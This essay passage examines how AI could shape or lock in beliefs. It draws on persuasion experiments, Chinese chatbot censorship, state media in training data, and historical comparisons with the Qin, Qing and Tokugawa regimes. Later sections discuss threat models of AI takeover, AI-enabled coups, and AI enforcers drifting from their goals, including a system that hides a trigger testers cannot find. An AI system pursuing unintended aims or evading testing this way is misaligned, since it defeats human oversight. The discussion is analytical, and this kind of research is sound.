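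The cost of reaching people keeps AI's advantage modest. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) used simulations to estimate that persuading a voter with a chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with $100 by traditional methods. However, campaigns already reach voters with billions of text messages in an American election cycle, and some reportedly use AI to reply.

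Some experiments have found smaller advantages for conversation. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored or interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the much larger British study of 2025, conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message. The British study is the better guide because of its size, although the answer may depend on the model and on how much it writes. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that short warnings about AI weakened its effect on attitudes and beliefs in two experiments with 3,208 people.

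Even with these limits, AI persuasion differs from any method the Qin or the Tokugawa used. A participant who changes a rating after a friendly conversation can't blame the threat of torture, as villagers who stepped on a Christian image could. The new view feels like the person's own conclusion, even when some of the claims behind it were made up. In an ordinary election, rival campaigns and newspapers can challenge those claims, but a government may be able to keep its critics' answers out of the AI systems people consult.

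### Filtering what people can learn

China's government already regulates what chatbots may tell the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. Pan and Xu (2026) report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that 238 services completed this process in 2024.

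The state leaves the filtering to the companies and then checks their work. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, audits the models' answers to politically sensitive questions and can fine companies or shut them down. The Qing court similarly held officials responsible for forbidden books found in their regions. Vague wording such as "harming the nation's image" also gives companies reason to block more than the law requires, much as Qing publishers avoided even harmless books.

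Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, a hundred times each. Among the Chinese models, when asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer about 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent. The highest rate among the American models was 2.8 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers when they did answer.

About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses left out or contradicted essential facts, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Another response, about internet censorship, omitted the system that blocks foreign websites and stated that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law.

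Chinese models might differ for reasons unrelated to the rules, such as their training text or their developers' money and skill. Pan and Xu tested for this. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which general weakness in the Chinese models would not explain. Asking in English instead of Chinese affected refusal rates much less than a model's country of origin did. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the rules took effect, refused only 10 per cent of the time. But that is a single model, and Pan and Xu say their evidence does not prove that the rules caused the refusals.

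Refusals can also have innocent causes. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, often refused to discuss political figures in Russian. But some of the recorded refusals were only statements that the model did not recognise the person.

A Qing scholar who could not find a book often knew that officials had banned it, and the danger may have made the book more interesting. A chatbot's refusal also shows the user that something is missing. But if the chatbot gives a fluent answer that leaves out the main fact, the user has no sign that anything is missing and no danger to make them curious, so they may never look further.

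### State media in training data

A government can also affect foreign companies' models, because models learn from the text that its media publish. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text. They found that 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The rate was about 41 times that of Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, it was as high as 24 per cent.

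They then tested how such text affects a model by giving Meta's open model Llama 2 additional training on state-coordinated media and comparing its answers with the original's. After training on as few as 6,400 extra documents, the new version's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original's nearly 80 per cent of the time. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to that of Chinese.

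Outsiders cannot repeat this experiment on commercial models because the training text is secret, so the researchers asked the models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine people who were not told which language each answer came from rated the Chinese one as more favourable in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the local language were also more favourable to the government where the press was less free.

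The team acknowledges in Good Authority that none of the six studies is conclusive on its own. The comparison across countries is a correlation, and people who write in different languages may hold different opinions for reasons other than censorship. The training experiment shows that the mechanism works, but only in one older model. Neither this research nor a related study shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated the American companies' models (Fortune, 2026).

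AI systems may distort people's beliefs without anyone intending it. Officials who remove posts about a protest from Chinese websites want to affect readers in China, but they also remove the posts from the text that future models will learn from. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of censorship bias in every model it covered. Its main concern was for Chinese speakers abroad, whom the censors may not have had in mind. The Qing ban could affect later readers only if a book had disappeared or a publisher was afraid to print it, but a chatbot can pass on the effects of censorship to someone in a free country who can easily find uncensored sources online.

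### Convergence through shared systems

Many people already write with the help of AI, which may affect their own opinions. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had set it up to favour one side, without asking it to argue. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

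Reading the suggestions may have persuaded the writers, or they may have come to believe what they had just written. The second process would resemble Kuran's account of how public statements gradually change private belief, except that nobody pressured the writers. The experiment measured opinions right after the writing, so it cannot show whether the change lasted.

When millions of people use the same system, small pushes in one direction could make their opinions more alike. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in which models learn beliefs from what people write and repeat them to users, who then hold them more firmly and write more text that expresses them. Developers train the next models on that text. The worry is that this could lead to lock-in, where some values or institutions become extremely hard to change for a very long time.

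The researchers tested the idea in simulations, where the loop reduced the variety of beliefs, and in records of real conversations with OpenAI's models. In the records, the range of ideas dropped suddenly when new versions came out and stayed lower. The hypothesis predicts this, but a new version can also attract different users or lead people to use it for different tasks. The simulations show that the loop can work under the researchers' assumptions, but the records do not show that any user's private beliefs changed.

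Parts of the loop are easier to observe. AI already writes a growing share of social media posts, according to research reviewed by Hackenburg and colleagues, so some of its writing will probably end up in later training data. Costello and colleagues found that people who trust AI more change their minds more readily after talking to it, but that frequent users were harder to persuade. This suggests that more use doesn't always mean more influence.

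Different systems may also draw their users in different directions. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that models' ratings of political figures differ with the models' region of origin and language. People in China and the United States could therefore come to think more like their compatriots and less like one another. Within a country, much would depend on how many systems people used and how much the developers' choices differed.

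AI systems could make people's beliefs converge without a decree, an inspector or an accuser. Users would not have to decide whether to conform, and nobody would have an incentive to pretend. This would also make the convergence hard to detect. Bai and colleagues could compare heavily banned fields with lightly banned ones, but if most people start using similar AI systems at about the same time, researchers will have few unaffected people to compare them with.

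## Whether AI would remove the limits on past control

The First Emperor meant his regime to be permanent, but rebels destroyed it within about fifteen years. Some writers on AI think a future ruler with the same ambition could succeed, because advanced AI could remove the practical obstacles that stopped earlier rulers.

They argue that past control of belief had limits: officials looked away, rulers needed their subjects' taxes and labour, nobody could see what a person privately believed, parents taught their children at home, rulers died, and other states interfered. They argue that advanced AI could remove each of these limits, and that control could then last indefinitely.

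### How control might become permanent

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) give the most detailed version in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. With AGI, they argue, people could store very detailed goals without losing information and build institutions that pursue those goals for millions of years, perhaps trillions. They claim only that this would be feasible, and they assume that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up such an institution and let it defend itself.

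They name four things that have upset states in the past: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and rebellion. A world government would have no foreign enemies. AGI systems do not age, and their owners could keep copies in many places. New technologies would stop upsetting society once people had invented all the important ones, or earlier if one power was so far ahead that no invention could help a rival catch up. A coup needs soldiers or police who join it or stand aside, and AI systems that shared the ruler's goals would do neither.

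In a chapter excerpted in Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes had been short-lived by nature or by luck. The Soviet state killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Caplan concluded that a totalitarian regime's survival depends on its leaders' successors. But a regime that wants to keep up with its rivals has to let those successors see how people live elsewhere, which weakens their faith in the system. He therefore feared any technology that solved the succession problem, and any movement towards a world government.

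In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how such a regime might work. A dominant power writes a constitution, trains an AGI to enforce it, and gives that AGI authority over the police and the army. The regime stores copies of the AGI in several places and restarts the original from time to time to check whether the goals of the working systems have changed. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

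He also thinks a ruler could start without most of this, because a government confident of holding power for ten years could use them to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Religious inspection in Japan grew in a similar way, from a few domains to the whole country. But the First Emperor also had a decade of nearly unchallenged power, and his dynasty still fell.

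### Officials who looked away

The Tokugawa evidence supports the point about officials well. Lords such as Matsukura Shigemasa put taxes first, and magistrates at Nagasaki avoided recording what they knew. Unlike these officials, an AI system that listened in every house and reported directly to Edo would have had no income to protect.

Cost would not prevent this for long. Finnveden and colleagues estimated in 2022 that renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, a full-time AI watcher for each of Tokugawa Japan's 30 million people would cost about $2.6 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues also cite estimates that the cost of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. After another decade at that rate, the watchers would cost between $9 billion and $440 billion a year, and a state could manage with far fewer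 watchers than people.

But it would matter who ran the system. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes a 2022 case in China's Henan province, where local officials reportedly turned savers' covid health codes red, which stopped them from travelling to protest after a banking scandal. A system under Shigemasa's control would likewise have served his interests, and he needed farmers more than converts to Buddhism.

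Somebody also has to act on what the system finds. Iran's government installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but women kept breaking it. Cameras did not stop the mass protests of January 2026 either, and the government used live ammunition and foreign militias to survive them. According to the *Journal of Democracy*'s page on Jie (Jason) Lian, Lian's later article on this "last-mile problem" argues that a regime's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. AI would remove this limit only if machines also made the arrests. Some systems already act alone in smaller matters. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) lists the absence of a human in the loop among the features of current surveillance that strengthen authoritarian power.

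Qing officials were seldom too lenient, and the vague rules also frightened publishers away from harmless books. A consistent AI censor would probably have destroyed many of the 1,783 banned titles that survive. But it might also have taught publishers exactly what they could print, and they might then have published some of the harmless books they had been afraid to print. A ruler who wanted publishers to avoid even harmless books would have to keep the rules vague on purpose. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this kind of fear already gives AI much of its power, because people censor themselves when they think a system might be watching.

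### What detection would have changed in Sotome

The hidden Christians of Sotome, on the coast near Nagasaki, taught their children by reciting prayers aloud. If the authorities in 1660 had owned a system that could recognise a Christian prayer through a wall, they would have found the village leaders within days. They would probably have acted against them, since the arrests of 1657 in the Ōmura domain, which included part of Sotome, were followed by mass executions.

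Such a system could have ended the faith without revealing anyone's private belief. A religion reaches the next generation only if someone tells a child about it. If the state had punished every such conversation, the faith would have died with the believers who kept silent. A community of 40,000 that managed to teach only half its children would have shrunk to about 1,250 in five generations.

However, the surveillance would have had to keep families silent, without a long break, for roughly a human lifetime, until nobody was left who remembered the prayers. If the inspections had stopped sooner, believers like the woman from Hasami could have begun teaching again.

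By the time of the Amakusa affair in 1805, better detection would have changed much less, because officials already had plenty of evidence and strong reasons not to use it. But if a machine had sent Edo proof that no magistrate could rewrite, the shogunate would have had to enforce its law against thousands of taxpayers or openly give it up, and it might have done either.

When the people a state is looking for are rare, even an accurate system mostly accuses the innocent, a statistical problem that Anastasopoulos and Lian consider permanent. A search of the whole of Japan would have run into this problem, because only about 30,000 of its 30 million people were hidden Christians. A test that was right 99 per cent of the time would have caught 29,700 of them and wrongly accused about 300,000 other people, so roughly ten in every eleven suspects would have been innocent. In a village of 1,000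 people of whom 900 were Christian, the same test would have accused 891 Christians and one other person.

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, but better evidence can. A second test whose mistakes were unrelated to those of the first would have cut the number of people wrongly accused to about 3,000. Officials can also start from a shorter list, as the Usuki domain did when it watched the descendants of known Christians. But tests tend to make the same mistakes, since a household with odd habits may fail all of them. People also adapt once they know what officials are looking for, as Inoue Masashige found.

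### Succession and foreign powers

Caplan's emphasis on succession fits Stalin and Mao better than it fits the Tokugawa. Japan's ban on Christianity outlasted all fifteen Tokugawa shoguns. In Qing China, the succession of 1735 reversed a policy, but the new one was harsher. Of the three regimes, only the Qin dynasty collapsed soon after its founder died, and its ban on books outlasted the dynasty.

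Ageing may also limit dictators less than one would expect. Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, estimated that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons. But the average is weak evidence about the rare ruler who has already dealt with rivals and rebels, and lock-in would need only one such ruler. MacAskill thinks AGI could lead to medicine that stops ageing. He also imagines Stalin training an AI to copy his personality and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies.

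Foreign powers did far more than the deaths of rulers to end the Qing and Tokugawa controls. Citing Jared Diamond, Finnveden and colleagues give the example of isolated Japan, which had almost given up firearms and began to rearm after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

AI would remove this limit if it helped one power to dominate the world. MacAskill adds that the same could happen without a dominant power if advanced weapons made territory much easier to defend than to conquer, since every regime could then keep what it had. In such a world, Perry's ships could not have threatened Edo, though foreign ideas might still have reached Japan. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in other societies were visibly richer and happier.

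### A ruler who does not need belief

Han Fei ranked forbidding thoughts above forbidding acts because a ruler could not watch everyone all the time. The Tokugawa wanted taxes and no more revolts, and they mostly settled for outward conformity. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a ruler with AGI might demand even less. If loyal AI systems did the work and commanded the army, people's beliefs would not endanger the ruler, who would have little reason to control them. The ruler would still have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival power, and perhaps from leaving to settle in space.

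On this reasoning, the Christians of Urakami might have been free to pray in public. But their usefulness had also protected them, and a lord whose machines grew the rice would have lost a strong reason to spare four villages at Amakusa. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, similarly argues that when AI replaces human labour, wealth becomes more concentrated and civil society less able to resist. People in that position would keep their beliefs only as long as the ruler did not care what they believed.

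Finnveden and colleagues give two reasons such a ruler might still suppress ideas. An argument or piece of information might unsettle the AI systems themselves. Or the ruler might depend on an older, more predictable kind of AI and want to stop anyone from inventing a better one.

Other rulers, such as the Yongzheng emperor and the early Meiji government, seem to have cared about belief for its own sake. Finnveden and colleagues list reverence for a particular religion among the goals an institution could preserve. A ruler with that goal would want sincere believers even if their labour were worth little.

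MacAskill thinks that people under a future dictator would probably support the regime, because the regime would have designed them to. Most new minds would be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences, and he expects that parents or states could eventually choose children's preferences too. Such a state would not need surveillance. But nobody has the techniques to design human preferences this way. The opinion changes that AI conversations produce today mostly fade within months, and even in Nazi schools, most children did not become committed anti-Semites.

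### A human ruler, an AI ruler and no ruler

The argument depends on who is in control. The closest parallel to the Qin, the Qing and the Tokugawa is a person or party that might rule with AI's help. Such rulers can change their minds, quarrel with their heirs and lose wars. They also have to gain power first. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar that the Forethought essay cites, looks at how a small group could use AI to do so. Obedient machines could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation coups have always needed and whose refusal has often stopped them.

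An AI system might instead hold power itself, whether to enforce a constitution that people wrote or to pursue aims that nobody intended. Finnveden and colleagues warn that AI systems will probably end up ruling if developers keep making them more capable without learning to control their goals. Tokugawa and Qing history offers little guidance on this case, because an AI ruler would have no heirs, might not need taxes, and might not care whether anybody professed an orthodoxy. Its rule could last as long as its goals stayed the same and nothing stronger opposed it.

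Lock-in could also happen without a ruler. Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views, and MacAskill suspects that moral progress may work the same way. If each generation could choose the values of the next, it might make its own morality permanent without anyone planning to. Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe another route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation, and that people could gradually lose their influence as AI takes over that work.

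Japan's temple registration is a small parallel, since priests and lords kept it going for their own reasons long after officials had stopped finding many Christians. Opponents can't overthrow an arrangement like this by removing a leader. But nobody would be guarding it, so a rival product, a new fashion or a political movement might break it up more easily than it could break up a dictatorship.

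### Whether AI enforcers would stay loyal

A regime meant to last thousands of years has to keep its aims intact. Japan's hidden Christians passed their stories on by memory, and Pontius Pilate became two men. Computers can avoid this kind of error by keeping several copies and accepting whatever most of them contain. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of damage at a given spot, a majority will be wrong there about 0.03 per cent of the time with three copies and about 0.001 per cent with five. This works only when damage to one copy is unrelated to damage to the others, so the copies would have to be kept in different places.

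People can preserve a text and still disagree about what it means. Scholars in Lu, Qi and Yan all had the *Songs* but interpreted them differently. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a whole mind that understands the goal and can judge new cases. But an AI system has to learn about a changing world to judge it, and they concede that learning might alter its values.

Finnveden and colleagues propose several safeguards against drift. The institution could often reset its systems to a version it had tested, and let less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For important decisions, it could run several copies of the original, give each the facts in a different order and compare their answers. Voting removes random mistakes but not those that all the copies share. Testing could also miss a system that behaves well until it sees the two prime factors of some enormous number.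 The system could recognise the factors by multiplying them together, but testers who did not know them could not include them in a test. Finnveden and colleagues answer that supervisors could take over whenever such an input appeared, and that better tools might reveal a system's intentions directly. They admit that they cannot rule out every source of drift.

A regime's last resort, and its surest protection against drift, is to forbid dangerous lines of thought and, in the extreme case, to halt philosophy and technological progress. A regime that already dominated the world could perhaps sustain such a ban, but one with foreign rivals could not do so for long, as Qing China and Tokugawa Japan discovered when better-armed ships arrived.

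### What suppression costs the ruler

People who fear punishment hide what they think, which makes them a poor source of information, as when the Yongzheng emperor consulted degree-holders about Lü Liuliang. An abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) calls the modern version the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". In a study that used Chinese censorship data, AI censored less accurately where there had already been more censorship and repression, because people's caution had removed useful information from its training data. Its accuracy fell further in crises, when people revealed what they really wanted, and more data did not easily solve the problem.

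Anastasopoulos and Lian add that officials manipulate the figures too. Local governments hide incidents when they must report stability and invent them when they must show vigilance. In November 2022, Chinese protesters against covid lockdowns held up blank sheets of paper, so censors had no forbidden words to find. The government eased its restrictions within weeks, after enforcing them for nearly three years.

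Gomes (2026) reaches a more conditional result with an economic model in which a government invests in digital surveillance. Harsh autocracy and rapid AI progress can go together if the surveillance works well. If it works badly, harsher rule reduces AI technology, output and welfare.

These findings point to a serious problem for a ruler who depends on a large, fearful population for information, as every present government does. They would matter much less to a ruler whose machines did the work and the research. Surveillance in every home would also make it harder for people to hide their views by being cautious, though it would not make them more honest with officials.

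### What Chinese history can show

MacAskill's main historical example of entrenched values is Chinese thought. He compares the Hundred Schools period before the Qin conquest, when thinkers such as the Confucians and Mohists competed, to molten glass that could take many shapes. By the Song dynasty (960 to 1279), he writes, "the glass had cooled and set". He believes the world is now in a period like that of the Hundred Schools, and that AI could end it. A video by A Happier World, based on his book, presents Confucianism as the official choice of every dynasty after the Qin until 1912.

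The history partly supports him. The Mohists disappeared, and Zhu Xi's reading of the classics remained the examination standard for nearly six centuries. But the first school to win power, the Legalists under the Qin, was not the one that lasted. Confucian doctrine also changed greatly while keeping the same name. Emperors used the classics to demand obedience, and Lü Liuliang used them to argue that Chinese people owed the Manchu emperors nothing. Whatever beliefs had become fixed by the Song still allowed people to draw opposite political conclusions.

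In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, Schliesser (2022) objects that MacAskill gives too much weight to technology and too little to institutions. The Hundred Schools flourished while China was divided among warring states, so anyone who wants values to stay open to change should ask which institutions prevent empires. Schliesser adds that writing, MacAskill's example of an earlier technology that gave ideas lasting influence, greatly increased the number of competing ideas. The examination system supports the emphasis on institutions, because the prospect of state jobs kept Zhu Xi's reading of the Confucian classics dominant.

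Three regimes are too few to establish a general rule, especially since all three governed farming societies in East Asia and Qing officials knew the story of the Qin. The regimes also had some lasting success. The chronicles of the states Qin conquered are gone, and so are most lines of Christian descent in Japan. MacAskill mentions the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France that a crusade and later persecution had wiped out by 1350. States could destroy some ideas permanently long before AI. No regime has ever ruled without the old limits, so history can show how they worked but not what would happen if AI removed them.

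So people can only guess at the probability. According to the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. The organisation's own rough estimate, for about the next century, is below 1 per cent. It assumes that a dictator who had the technology and tried to entrench power permanently would succeed about one time in twenty, partly because other people would resist. The two figures are closer than they look, because 5 per cent spread evenly over ten centuries is about 0.5 per cent per century. MacAskill considers it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will shape the very long-term future, but he counts any lasting outcome, including one in which AI systems enforce liberal institutions.
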